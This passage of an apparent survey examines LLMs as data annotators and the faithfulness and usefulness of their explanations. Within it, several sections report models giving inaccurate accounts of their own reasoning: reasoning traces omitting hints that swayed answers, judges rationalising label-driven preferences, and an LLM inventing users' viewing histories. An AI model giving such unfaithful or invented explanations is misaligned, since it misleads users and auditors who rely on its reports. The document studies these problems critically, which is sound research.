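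The recommended values of ε are based partly on how the test behaved. With ε above 0.3, all four models tested passed on nearly every dataset, and with ε below 0.05, they failed on nearly every one. These results show the range in which the test can tell models apart, but not how many worse labels a researcher should accept to avoid paying an annotator.

The word "win" can also mislead readers into thinking the model was better than the annotators. At an ε of 0.15, the model in the example "wins" against three people who were all slightly better than it was. The result is still useful because it rules out a human lead of 15 percentage points.

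A failure can be equally misleading, because the sample may just have been too small. With the same percentages on about 250 items, the model would also pass at an ε of 0.10. At an ε of zero, it would never reliably pass, however many items people labelled, because the people did better than the model.

A researcher who chooses ε after seeing the labels can often decide whether the model passes. In the example, the result changes at an ε of about 0.14. Calderon and colleagues ask researchers to explain their choice of ε. It would also help to set ε in advance and report the smallest value at which the model passes, so that readers who weigh the costs differently can judge for themselves.

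### Ten datasets and six models

Calderon and colleagues ran the test on ten datasets with six models, which were two versions each of Gemini 1.5 and GPT-4o and small open models from Meta and Mistral. The open models couldn't process images, so the last two tasks used only four models. The table shows the results for prompts with no solved examples.

| Task | Annotators | ε | Models that passed | Highest ρ |
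|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relations between words (WAX) | 8 crowdworkers | 0.10 | 2 of 6 | 0.74 |
| Sentiment about aspects of restaurants (CEBaB-A) | 10 crowdworkers | 0.10 | 5 of 6 | 0.94 |
| Star ratings of restaurants (CEBaB-S) | 10 crowdworkers | 0.10 | 6 of 6 | 0.90 |
| Framing of climate news (Framing) | 4 skilled | 0.15 | 5 of 6 | 0.92 |
| Quality of prompts (10k Prompts) | 13 skilled | 0.15 | 2 of 6 | 0.80 |
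| Emotional support for queer youth (LGBTeen) | 4 experts | 0.20 | 2 of 6 | 0.77 |
| Better of two chatbot conversations (MT-Bench) | 3 experts | 0.20 | 0 of 6 | 0.77 |
| Quality of summaries (SummEval) | 3 experts | 0.20 | 0 of 6 | 0.62 |
| Features of skin lesions (Lesion) | 6 skilled | 0.15 | 2 of 4 | 0.81 |
| Descriptions of abstract shapes (KiloGram) | 50 crowdworkers | 0.10 | 1 of 4 | 0.61 |

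Models passed in 25 of 56 cases. (Calderon and colleagues write that almost all models passed on the skin lesions, but in their own figures two of four did.) Accuracy would have been a poor guide to which models passed. GPT-4o passed on WAX, where it matched the majority label 38% of the time, but failed on MT-Bench, where it did so 68% of the time. The small sample may partly explain the MT-Bench failure, since each expert had labelled only 82 items on average.

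An overall result can hide large differences within a task. On the skin lesions, every model passed on colour features, such as a bluish glow, but the models did poorly on asymmetry and irregular borders. In the emotional support ratings, which covered ten qualities, every model passed on sensitivity and failed on four others, many of which call for emotional intelligence or an understanding of context.

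The summaries exposed a weakness in the test. Experts rated how consistent each summary was with its source, and the majority rating was the top score of 5 for 89% of summaries. Mistral's model also gave mostly 5s, so it often tied with the experts and was the only model that appeared to score well on consistency. Yet its ratings across the whole dataset had a correlation of just 0.12 with the experts'. Calderon and colleagues point out that a program giving every summary a 5 would pass the test for consistency, and they propose giving more weight to items with rare labels.

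Adding four solved examples to the prompt improved nearly every model, and two models then passed the test on the summaries. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made results worse in 45% of cases.

### Testing a panel instead of each person

The alt-test requires a record of which annotator gave which label, and each annotator must have labelled enough items for a meaningful comparison with the model. Crowdsourced datasets often meet neither condition. Hundreds of people may each label a few items, and the published files often don't identify who gave each label.

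*ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) proposes a version of the original test that needs only three or more labels per item, no matter who gave them. Eleven of the 20 datasets in the study did not meet the requirements of existing tests. The team includes all three researchers who created the original test.

Their test works by resampling. A computer draws items at random from the dataset, with repeats allowed, and picks three human labels for each. It calculates Krippendorff's alpha for these labels, then replaces one label per item with the model's and calculates alpha again. It repeats the whole process several hundred times. If R_human and R_mixed are the two alphas, the quantity of interest is

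(R_mixed − R_human) + 0.1 × (1 − R_human)

The first part of the test quantity is the change in agreement when the model joins the panel, and the second is a margin that allows disagreement to rise by a tenth. For example, if people have an alpha of 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40. It may rise to 0.44, so alpha may fall to 0.56. The model passes if the 5th percentile of the test quantity across the resamples is above zero. For panels of k labels, the margin is multiplied by 3/k, because replacing one label in ten changes alpha less than replacing one in three.

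The criterion is now whether a panel stays about as consistent when the model replaces a typical member, rather than how many individuals the model can match. The margin no longer depends on the kind of annotators, but it still depends on a chosen number. Omar and colleagues chose 0.1 using simulated data with known correct labels. With 200 items, the test accepted 98% of the simulated models that were more accurate than the simulated people, and fewer than 5% of those that were less accurate. With 100 items, it still accepted 88% of the more accurate models. At the same rate of wrong acceptances, it accepted more good models than the alt-test did.

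They then tested 18 models on real data, including GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With the default prompt, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, or 35%. Counting each model's best result from up to five types of prompt raised this to 95, or 47%, though each extra prompt gives a model another chance to pass by luck. On this more generous count, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of 20 datasets, and the two GPT-5.6 models passed on 8 and 9 of 17. Strong recent models therefore still fail on many tasks, but the pass rates don't show whether models have improved as annotators since 2025, because the criterion and the datasets have changed.

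Whether a model passed the test depended more on the task than on the model. With the default prompt, every model passed the test on restaurant reviews, and none passed it on persuasion, hate speech or loneliness. On the loneliness data, the human annotators' alpha was 0.90, and no mixed panel scored above 0.61.

One set of images came with correct labels, so Omar and colleagues could check the replacement test's results. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the average person, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is reassuring, but people correctly labeled these images of things like cats and trucks 94% of the time, and researchers most need a replacement test for tasks where no correct labels are available.

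The test is not very informative when human annotators hardly agree. The margin is then at its widest, and in the simulations, a model that labelled at random began to pass once the human alpha fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. Below that level, replacing the annotators may change very little, because their labels contained almost no reliable information.

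### When annotators disagree for good reasons

Annotators sometimes disagree because an item has more than one defensible reading, as with the inference pair about "almost half". Researchers call this human label variation.

Replacement tests are badly suited to items on which annotators disagree. Calderon and colleagues prove that for labels, a model that always gives the majority answer gets a perfect ρ of 1. Suppose 55 of 100 people say that a premise makes a hypothesis true and 45 say that it leaves the question open. A model that answers "true" on every item of this kind would be the ideal annotator by that measure, even though its labels would never include the answer that 45 people gave.

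In *A Rose by Any Other Name*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2024) tried to predict the whole spread of labels for 341 inference pairs from ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 crowdworkers labelled each pair. Collecting that many labels is expensive, so they wanted to estimate the spread from a few labels and some explanations. Earlier work had shown that explanations written by people help with this, and Chen and colleagues replaced them with explanations written by the model.

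First, an LLM lists as many explanations as it can for each of the three possible labels. Next, the researchers choose explanations to match a few human labels. For example, if three of five people chose entailment, one neutral and one contradiction, the researchers take the three longest explanations for entailment and the longest one for each of the other labels. Finally, the LLM receives the pair with these labels and explanations as a multiple-choice question. To estimate the spread of human labels, the researchers take the probability the LLM gives to each option as the first word of its answer, and average over different orders of the options and explanations.

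They compared the estimates with the 100 votes on four measures. The easiest to interpret is the total variation distance,

TVD = ½ Σ |p(y) − q(y)|

where p(y) is the share of people who chose label y and q(y) is the estimate. If people split 60/30/10 and the model estimates 50/45/5, the distance is 0.15, meaning that 15 of 100 votes would have to move to make the two match. The Jensen–Shannon distance (JSD) also runs from "identical" upwards. Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) does too, but it heavily penalises an estimate that gives almost no probability to a label that people did choose. Distance correlation looks across all the items and is higher when the estimates vary along with the human votes. In the table, lower is better for the first three measures and higher for the last.

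| Estimate based on | KL | JSD | TVD | Distance correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four expert labels, no model | 3.604 | 0.282 | 0.296 | 0.688 |
| Llama 3 alone | 0.259 | 0.262 | 0.284 | 0.689 |
| Llama 3, expert labels, human explanations | 0.238 | 0.250 | 0.269 | 0.771 |
| Llama 3, expert labels, model explanations | 0.234 | 0.247 | 0.266 | 0.760 |
| Llama 3, one model explanation for every label | 0.295 | 0.278 | 0.310 | 0.744 |
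| GPT-4o alone | 0.265 | 0.263 | 0.289 | 0.703 |
| GPT-4o, expert labels, human explanations | 0.187 | 0.207 | 0.223 | 0.769 |
| GPT-4o, expert labels, model explanations | 0.192 | 0.209 | 0.226 | 0.761 |
| GPT-4o, one model explanation for every label | 0.252 | 0.242 | 0.275 | 0.752 |

Replacing human explanations with the model's made almost no difference, which supports the paper's main claim. The method also worked with Llama 3 and five ordinary crowdworker labels per item, for which no human explanations existed. The total variation distance was 0.275, and the distance correlation rose to 0.849, the best of all. A third model, Mixtral, failed to use either human or model explanations.

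But even the best estimates, at a distance of 0.223, put an average of 22 of 100 votes on the wrong label. Much of the improvement also came from the labels. When Llama 3 received one explanation for every label, without being told what anyone had chosen, its estimates were further from the human votes on all three distance measures than with no explanations. As with *EVADE*, the existence of an explanation was little evidence for its label.

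Chen and colleagues tested whether the content of the explanations mattered by swapping in explanations from unrelated pairs that argued for the same labels. The estimates became much worse, so irrelevant explanations do harm. But the test doesn't show how much relevant explanations help, because the prompts contained either the pair alone or labels with explanations, never labels without explanations.

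Human approval was a poor way to choose explanations for this purpose. One annotator read 1,581 of Llama 3's explanations and judged whether each was accurate and gave a reasonable argument for a label. Estimates based on the rejected explanations were as good as those based on the approved ones, or slightly better. Chen and colleagues suspect that the rejected explanations were more varied. The differences are tiny and depend on one reader's taste, but they make sense when the aim is to represent 100 people, because there is little reason to remove arguments that one person finds unpersuasive.

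Omar and colleagues have since addressed part of the problem with a stricter version of their test, which a model also fails if it makes a panel much more uniform than people are. They leave it to future work to test whether the spread of a model's own answers matches the spread of human answers.

Chen and colleagues' method no longer needs people to write explanations, but it still needs four or five human labels for every item.

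### From agreeing with people to replacing them

Calderon and colleagues write that researchers can "confidently rely" on a model's annotations once it has passed the test, but the test can't support that much confidence.

A model can share mistakes with people, just as two models can. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't detect such errors, and neither can any other test that uses the same people as its standard. Weak annotators are also easier for a model to match, so a researcher could help a model pass by hiring them. Calderon and colleagues concede that they can't fully prevent this and ask researchers to publish the human labels and report how well the annotators agreed.

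Both tests also compare the model with one annotator, whereas in practice it often replaces all of them. Suppose each of three people labels 80% of yes-or-no items correctly and their mistakes are independent. Their majority vote is then correct

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 ≈ 0.90

of the time. A model that is also right 80% of the time is a fair substitute for any one of these people, but using it in place of the three-person vote doubles the error rate. Running the model three times won't bring back the difference, because it will tend to repeat its mistakes.

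A model can pass the test while ignoring minority views. Omar and colleagues simulated a large and a small group of annotators with different ideas of the correct label. A model that followed the large group usually passed, while one that followed the small group rarely did when the large group dominated. In their real data, the mixed panel agreed more than the all-human panel in 49 of the 71 passes with the default prompt. They take this as a sign that the model was better than another human annotator. That may be true, but a model that always sided with the majority would also raise agreement.

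Omar and colleagues looked for this problem in DICES-350, a collection of chatbot conversations that people from different backgrounds rated for safety. Four models passed when the panels mixed everyone together. When they tested the models separately within 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race, only Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, passed in all of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro and both GPT-5.6 models failed among Latinx annotators. A model tested 13 times is more likely to fail at least once by chance, so these results don't prove that the three models misjudge what Latinx people find unsafe. But the failures, which the pooled test did not reveal, are a good reason to check before replacing those annotators.

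For subjective tasks, Calderon and colleagues suggest giving more weight to annotators from minority groups or to items that only one person flagged as offensive. This makes the test more sensitive to minority views, but the researcher has to decide in advance whose disagreement deserves the extra weight.

A pass also applies only to the model and prompt the researchers tested. In *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?*, Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar (2026) had 17 older models label hateful comments in Bangla from a new collection of 5,000. They told each model to act as an annotator with a certain identity, such as "female" or "politician", and changed only that identity or the amount of detail in the instructions. Labels often changed with small differences in wording, and larger models weren't consistently more reliable. With the identity "politician", for example, GPT-4o mini had an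 F1 of just 42.4% against the human labels.

Hasan and colleagues count it as bias when a model's label changes with its assigned identity. This seems too strict, since women and men sometimes disagree about what is hateful, and one might expect a model told to answer as a woman or a man to reflect that. But whoever writes the prompt can then change the labels by adding a word or two, while a researcher using human annotators would have to recruit different people to do the same.

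The data can also change. A model that passed on last year's posts may mislabel posts that use this year's slang, and passing on restaurant reviews doesn't show that a model can label medical notes. Calderon and colleagues recommend testing every domain separately and correcting for all the comparisons together, so five domains with three annotators each would mean 15 comparisons. They consider how to handle hundreds of domains an open problem. A model may also have been trained on the human labels in a public dataset, in which case it could do well on those items without being able to label new ones.

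Each of these checks needs new human labels. If three people each label 100 items, that makes 300 labels, which is much less work than labelling a whole collection but has to be repeated whenever the task, prompt or model changes substantially. The people also have to work without seeing the model's answers, because those answers could anchor their judgments and let a poor model pass.

A model that passes can still produce wrong research findings. GPT-4o had good agreement on the global warming headlines and still reversed the result. A team that has paid for human labels to test a model should therefore also use them to correct the model's totals, whether or not the model passed.

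## What an acceptable explanation reveals about the model

An agreement score shows how often a model chooses the same labels as people, but not why it chooses them. Even if the model also writes an explanation that people find acceptable, that explanation may not be the real reason for its choice, as the 2021 experiments with GPT-3 already suggested.

### Explaining answers that GPT-3 didn't choose

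GPT-3 had been explaining gold labels rather than its own answers, so for an appendix Wiegreffe and colleagues had it answer the 250 test items for each task without writing explanations. It got 50.8% of the CommonsenseQA questions and 46% of the SNLI pairs right, where guessing would get 20% and 33%, respectively.

They then compared the ratings of explanations for labels GPT-3 had chosen with the ratings of explanations for labels it had not. In the table, 1 means every rater said yes and −1 means every rater said no.

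| Raters' question | CommonsenseQA, chosen | CommonsenseQA, passed over | SNLI, chosen | SNLI, passed over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the explanation acceptable? | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| Does it add new information? | 0.0 | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.2 |
| Does it support the label? | 0.7 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.1 |

People's acceptance of an explanation didn't show whether GPT-3 had chosen the label being explained. On CommonsenseQA, raters accepted the explanation in about three-quarters of their votes, whether or not GPT-3 had chosen the label. On SNLI, raters slightly preferred the explanations of labels it had not chosen. Raters on CommonsenseQA did, however, find the explanations of chosen labels more factual and more supportive of the label.

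Wiegreffe and colleagues conclude that the explanations are not faithful enough for real-world use. They suggest that GPT-3 may have learned facts about several answer options, which would let it write a decent case for any of them. This ability doesn't prove its explanations of chosen labels were false, since a person who can argue both sides of a question may still be honest about their own view.

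The labels in both groups were correct according to the datasets. The appendix therefore shows that GPT-3 could argue for correct answers it had failed to predict. It doesn't show how convincingly GPT-3 could defend its own wrong answers, which Wiegreffe and colleagues leave to future work. They warn that such explanations could mislead users.

### Predicting the model's answer

Researchers can test an explanation against the model by checking whether it helps a reader predict the model's output, a property called simulatability. Suppose a model labels a film review as negative, and the explanation it generates is that the review calls the film slow. A reader who believes this will expect the model to label other reviews that call a film slow as negative too. If the model labels them as positive, the explanation was wrong or left out something important.

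In the easiest version of the test, the reader sees the explanation and predicts the model's answer to the same question. But an explanation can pass this test just by giving the answer away, which researchers call label leakage. Sun and colleagues give the example of a question about where in Spanish-speaking North America to get a great cup of coffee. The options are Mexico, a diner, a kitchen, a canteen and "mildred's coffee shop". The explanation is that Mexico is one of the largest coffee producers, so a reader can pick the right option without seeing the question.

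In a test of how much explanations leak the answer, people saw the answer options and a human-written explanation for each of 100 questions, but not the question. The majority picked the correct option for 43% of the CoS-E explanations and 78% of those from ECQA, the better collection.

Leaks are hard to avoid. Just over half of the 1,221 hand-sorted CoS-E explanations gave the answer away, and only 59 added background knowledge without doing so. One of those 59 accompanies a question about what would not be true of a basketball with a hole in it, and reads "Air cannot stay in any object that has a hole in it". Many readers would probably still guess the answer, "full of air", because it is the only option that mentions air.

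Sun and colleagues point out that leakage doesn't make an explanation less useful to a person who wants to understand an answer. An explanation of why the answer is Mexico will mention Mexico. But leakage spoils the simulatability test, because "the answer is Mexico because it's Mexico" would let a reader predict the model's answer perfectly without learning anything about how the model works.

### Highlighted evidence and self-written reasons

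Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, reduce this problem by asking about a different question. They took 1,204 pairs of questions, each pair about the same Wikipedia passage. A small open model answered one question, and a predictor, GPT-5-mini, then had to guess the model's answer to the other. It guessed once without an explanation of the model's original answer and once with one. The measure is

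gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

Some explanations came from a program that altered parts of the passage, recorded which changes affected the model's answer most, and put the most influential sentence or words into a fixed template, such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". The model wrote the others itself, either as a short justification after its answer or as step-by-step reasoning before it. The table gives the gains in percentage points for three models.

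| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most influential sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Most influential words | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| Influential evidence, reworded by an LLM | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Justification after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Reasoning before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |

Justifications written after the answer hardly helped, although they are the closest of the five to the texts that crowdworkers usually rate. Having an LLM reword the evidence more fluently gained only about two points, far less than quoting the most influential sentence in a clumsy template.

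Step-by-step reasoning did best, but mostly because of information that has little to do with the particular model. When Hong and Roth used Llama's reasoning to predict the other two models' answers, the average gain was 18.2 points, compared with 24.0 for Llama's own answers. About three quarters of the benefit therefore seems to come from information about the passage, which helps predict any competent model's answers. The same may be true of the highlighted sentences, since a sentence that affects one model's answer probably affects the others' too.

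In one of their examples, the predictor had to guess what a model would answer when asked for the founding date of the Office of Eastern Medicine. Without an explanation, it guessed 1890. With the model's earlier reasoning, which included the fact that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine, it correctly switched to "no answer". But that reasoning had practically answered the new question, so this is close to another leak.

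Reasoning could also mislead the predictor. In another case, it correctly predicted that the model would name El Temür as the suspected killer of Tugh Temür, but switched to "no answer" after reading that El Temür had supposedly poisoned somebody else.

All these predictions came from an LLM, and Hong and Roth leave open how closely they match what people would predict.

### What reasoning leaves out

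Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. Because the trace comes first, it can influence the answer, unlike a justification written afterwards. But it may still leave out something that influenced the answer more.

Researchers can test whether a model's reasoning trace leaves out causes of its answer by adding a hint to the question, such as a remark that an expert favours option B. If the model switches to B and the trace never mentions the expert, the trace has left out a cause. Turpin, Michael and colleagues reported in 2023 that models often omit such cues from their reasoning. Anthropic researchers found in 2025 that newer reasoning models also rarely mentioned hints that had clearly affected their answers. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) summarises both findings.

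Models released since then may mention hints more often, so the 2025 result may not apply to them. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that LLMs' explanations of themselves help predict their behaviour. This is compatible with the 2025 result, because a trace can be informative about most questions and still omit the influence an investigator is looking for.

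### Judges that explain a preference

Tapwal and colleagues ran a version of the hint test on LLM judges. Each judge read a document and two summaries of it, chose the better summary and explained the choice. The same LLM had written both summaries, but the researchers could label one as an LLM's and the other as an older summarising program's.

Five small open models served as judges and made 1,000 comparisons each. Without labels, each model picked summary 1 between 460 and 550 times. When summary 1 was labelled as the LLM's, each picked it at least 750 times, and three picked it every time.

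The experiment by Tapwal and colleagues suggests that irrelevant labels can change a judge's verdict, but it doesn't show which label the judges favoured, so it doesn't support the conclusion that they were biased towards LLMs. When the researchers swapped the labels, the judges still picked summary 1 at least 750 times, although it now carried the other label. Elsewhere the paper reports a shift in the opposite direction for the swapped labels, so its figures contradict each other. It also gives no confidence intervals.

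The models judging pairs of summaries could declare a tie, but with the simplest prompt they never did. Two people each compared 100 pairs and called 94 and 92 of them ties. The models were therefore usually explaining a preference between summaries that people found equally good.

Asking the judges to assess accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding helped only when the labels were hidden, and they then declared ties in 71% to 84% of comparisons. When the labels were visible, ties fell to between 8% and 22%, and in most of the remaining comparisons the judges preferred the summary labelled as the LLM's. The criteria apparently gave them more ways to justify a preference.

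A stricter procedure made the verdicts less sensitive to irrelevant labels. The judges first wrote notes with supporting quotations, then scored the summaries using only those notes, which they could no longer change. They declared ties in more than 80% of comparisons, both with and without labels. This still doesn't prove that the notes describe everything that influenced the verdicts.

### Raters who can't check the cause

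Human raters can judge only what they can see, such as how detailed and confident a text is. The film recommendations in *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* are a good test of this because the researchers knew that the system had found each film by following links in a database. For example, it went from *Interstellar*, which a user had watched, to another film listed as a drama.

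An LLM wrote explanations from different amounts of information, and 216 people rated five types of them from 1 to 5. The only type based on the actual path through the database came last, with an average of 3.12. The highest average, 3.63, went to a type written without the path or the user's viewing history. The prompt gave only the film's title and said that the user was a layperson and that the explanation should make the system more transparent. When it lacked information about the user's tastes, the LLM tended to invent a viewing history or a favourite genre.

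This shows that the raters didn't mark invented reasons down, but not that people prefer them, because the other three types scored almost as well, between 3.49 and 3.57. The explanations based on the true path were also much shorter, at about 28 words, and raters generally gave longer texts higher scores. Readers might have liked the true explanations more if they had contained more detail.

Explanations that were harder to read also scored higher, with a correlation of 0.31 among human raters and 0.53 among the 14 LLM raters. The LLMs favoured longer explanations too, so replacing the human raters with LLMs would not have removed the preference for length.

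Both people and LLMs rated explanations as more transparent when the prompt had asked for transparency. In the human study, two types of explanation used that instruction, and in both the LLM had no information about how the recommender worked, so writing in the style of a transparent explanation was enough to raise the score.

### Useful to a reader, whatever the cause

An explanation might still be worth having if it helps people get things right. Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?*, tested this with three models that are now old, including GPT-3. Five people answered each question, saw a model's explanation and answered again. The researchers took the majority answer each time and sorted the explanations as follows:

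- useful, if the answer was wrong before and right afterwards
- not useful, if it was wrong afterwards
- unsure, if it was right both times

On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts, 18% of the explanations were useful, 35% were not, and 47% fell under "unsure". On OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice set, the figures were 15%, 55% and 30%.

The 18% figure understates how useful the explanations were, because an explanation could count as useful only if people had started with a wrong answer. At most 53% of the StrategyQA questions met this condition, so people corrected at least a third of their wrong answers after reading an explanation. But the questions are yes-or-no, so anyone who changes a wrong answer ends up right, even if they changed it for a bad reason.

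An explanation can count as "useful" by this measure even when it gets a key fact wrong. One such explanation addressed whether Al Capone could have read works from the Harlem Renaissance. It said that the movement began in the late 1600s and that Capone was born in 1888, which led people to the correct answer, "yes". The Harlem Renaissance actually took place in the early twentieth century, during Capone's lifetime.

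A model that answered more questions correctly did not necessarily explain them better. T5-Large, which is much smaller than GPT-3, got 67% of the StrategyQA questions right, compared with GPT-3's 60%. But people were wrong 44% of the time after reading T5-Large's explanations, compared with 26% after reading GPT-3's.

Joshi and colleagues also tested whether people could apply an explanation to similar questions they hadn't seen. One question asks whether the Moscow Kremlin could fit inside Disneyland, and the human-written explanation gives their areas as 68 and 85 acres. Someone who understands this should also be able to say whether the Kremlin is bigger than Disneyland. Other new questions rephrased the original or required similar reasoning. Useful explanations helped people answer the new questions, while "not useful" ones often led people to change right answers to wrong ones.

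The researchers then built an automatic version of this test, called GEN-U, in which two small language models take the place of the reader. One answers the similar questions with the explanation and the other without it. Each question gets a score:

- 1 if only the model with the explanation is right
- 0 if both are right
- −1 if the model with the explanation is wrong

GEN-U is the most common score across the similar questions. Its association with usefulness to people was 0.227 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with only 0.035 for whether the model had answered the original question correctly. GEN-U is clearly the better measure, but Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that it is still a poor substitute for asking people. When they trained T5-Large to raise its GEN-U score, the share of useful explanations rose only from 15% to 17%.

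This test resembles simulatability, but the reader has to find the right answer instead of predicting the model's. The two goals conflict when the model is wrong. An explanation that accurately reports a model's mistaken reasoning helps a reader predict the model's mistakes, but a reader who trusts the explanation will make the same mistakes.

### When the cause matters

For many purposes, a reason only needs to be true and support the conclusion. A student who wants to understand an answer, or a researcher who wants a sound explanation for a dataset, doesn't need to know what caused the output. "A dog cannot carry something while asleep" is a good reason for the label "contradiction" whatever happened inside GPT-3. Similarly, a mathematician can check a proof without knowing how anyone found it.

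This is a strong argument, but it works only if somebody can and does check the reason. A reader can find the mistake about the Harlem Renaissance by looking in an encyclopedia. A claim about the system itself has value only if it is true of the system, which a user may not be able to check. A user of a film service knows whether they like dramas, but can't tell whether the system used that fact.

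Auditing a model means examining how it reaches its decisions, so it depends on explanations that describe that process accurately. Suppose a bank's model rejects a loan application, with the explanation that the applicant's income is too low. The income may really be low, and a loan officer may agree that this is a good reason to refuse. But if the model approves people with the same income from a richer neighbourhood, the explanation leaves out what decided the case.

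An auditor could find a thousand such explanations reasonable and never discover the problem. To find it, the auditor would have to change the address on an application, keep everything else the same, and see whether the decision changed.

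## Whether explanations help people catch wrong answers

An auditor can test a model by changing the address on a loan application and seeing whether the model's output changes. Most users see only the model's answer, perhaps with an explanation, and must decide whether to accept it. An explanation helps them if it makes them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones.

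### Two rates

Avoiding overreliance on wrong answers is only half of the task. Appropriate reliance also means accepting the right ones, so it takes two measurements:

A = right answers accepted / all right answers

R = wrong answers rejected / all wrong answers

Somebody who accepts everything has an A of 1 and an R of 0. If the model is right on a share p of yes-or-no questions, then

agreement with the model = pA + (1 − p)(1 − R)

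accuracy of the person's decisions = pA + (1 − p)R

The number of correct decisions doesn't show how often a person accepts right answers or rejects wrong ones, and neither does the number of times they agree with the model. Suppose a model is right on 80 of 100 questions. One person accepts every answer, while another accepts 72 of the right answers and 12 of the wrong ones. Both make 80 correct decisions, but the first catches none of the 20 errors, while the second catches 8 but also rejects 8 right answers. The second person agrees with the model 84 times, and so would someone who accepted 64 of the right answers and all 20 wrong ones. Trust ratings are even less informative, because a person who trusts a model a great deal may be right or wrong to do so.

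### Before LLMs wrote the explanations

By 2020, several studies had reported that people make better decisions when an AI system explains its recommendations. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) compared eight of these studies and found that the system alone would have done better than people with its help. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people were right 51.1% of the time by themselves and 74.6% with the system's help, while the system alone was right 87.0% of the time. When the system is more accurate than people, an explanation that led people to accept every recommendation would look very successful.

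Bansal and colleagues picked items on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that always accepting its answer would not be the best strategy. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). Some saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which highlighted influential words in the reviews or justified an LSAT answer in ordinary sentences.

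People working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone, but explanations added no significant improvement over the confidence score. Explanations made participants more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct, so their losses when the AI was wrong roughly offset their gains when it was right.

In an earlier pilot with 150 crowdworkers, one group saw highlighted words that supported the AI's verdict on a beer review, and another also saw the words against it, highlighted in a second colour. The second group followed wrong recommendations less often than the first but performed worse overall. In the main study, Bansal and colleagues showed both sides only when the AI was unsure, but this did not significantly improve performance either.

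### Hard problems with half the answers wrong

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked the same question about the texts that LLMs now produce in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They wanted participants who could follow an explanation but not easily check the answer themselves, so they recruited high-school graduates and gave them mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges. Each participant judged whether the reasoning model DeepSeek R1's answers to eight problems were correct, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment. Four of the answers were right and four were wrong.

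Palod and colleagues randomly assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. One group saw only the answer. The other groups also saw either R1's full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace by GPT-4o mini, an explanation of why the answer was right, or arguments for and against the answer. Another model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the explanations and arguments after R1 had answered.

The paper gives the overall accuracy of people's judgments and the share of right answers they accepted. Because half of the answers were wrong, the share of wrong answers they rejected follows from these figures:

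R = 2 × accuracy − A

For the supporting explanation, for example, it is 2 × 58.3 − 75.0 = 41.6%. The third column below contains these derived figures.

| What people saw with the problem | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected (derived) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.9% | 46.7% | 53.8% |
| Supporting explanation | 75.0% | 41.6% | 58.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 76.0% | 44.8% | 60.4% |
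| Summary of the trace | 64.6% | 47.8% | 56.2% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 53.1% | 60.4% |

Random guessing would reject half of the wrong answers. Only the group with arguments on both sides did better, and only slightly. The supporting explanation and the trace raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 percentage points but didn't help people find the wrong ones.

Palod and colleagues also report how often people accepted wrong answers. These rates differ slightly from the derived ones, probably because the two sets of results don't cover exactly the same responses. Based on the reported rates, people rejected 45.8% of wrong answers with the answer alone and 46.0% with the trace. The rejection rate is still highest in the two-sided condition and lowest with the supporting explanation, but the trace no longer appears to lower it.

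### Checking the claims about false trust

Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. In their results, it was 47.3% when people saw the answer alone, 43.9% with a supporting explanation and 41.9% with a reasoning trace. Yet they write that traces and supporting explanations "significantly increased" false trust compared with the answer alone. People who saw a supporting explanation accepted more wrong answers, but the increase in right answers accepted was larger, so wrong answers made up a smaller share of those accepted.

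Palod and colleagues suggest that false trust was so high in the answer-only group because its members knew too little to judge. But all five groups came from the same pool, so either the explanations supplied something this group lacked or the difference was due to chance.

They also write that people accepted more right answers and rejected more wrong ones than with the answer alone only when they saw the two-sided explanation. But by either set of figures, people who saw the summary did both too, although they rejected wrong answers only one to three points more often than with the answer alone.

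In each group, 25 people judged four wrong answers each, so every rejection rate is based on about a hundred judgments. The two-sided group caught about six more errors per hundred than the group with only the answer. Even if all the judgments were independent, the 95% margin of error for this difference would be about 14 points either way, and they are not independent because each person made several. Palod and colleagues report these comparisons without significance tests. The rise in acceptance of right answers is better supported, but it is only slightly larger than its margin of error.

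People were equally accurate with the trace and the two-sided explanation (60.4%), which also counts against the claim that only the two-sided explanation helped them tell right answers from wrong. Both groups accepted right answers 20.8 points more often than wrong ones, compared with 7.6 points for people who saw the answer alone. The two-sided group was more sceptical of both right and wrong answers.

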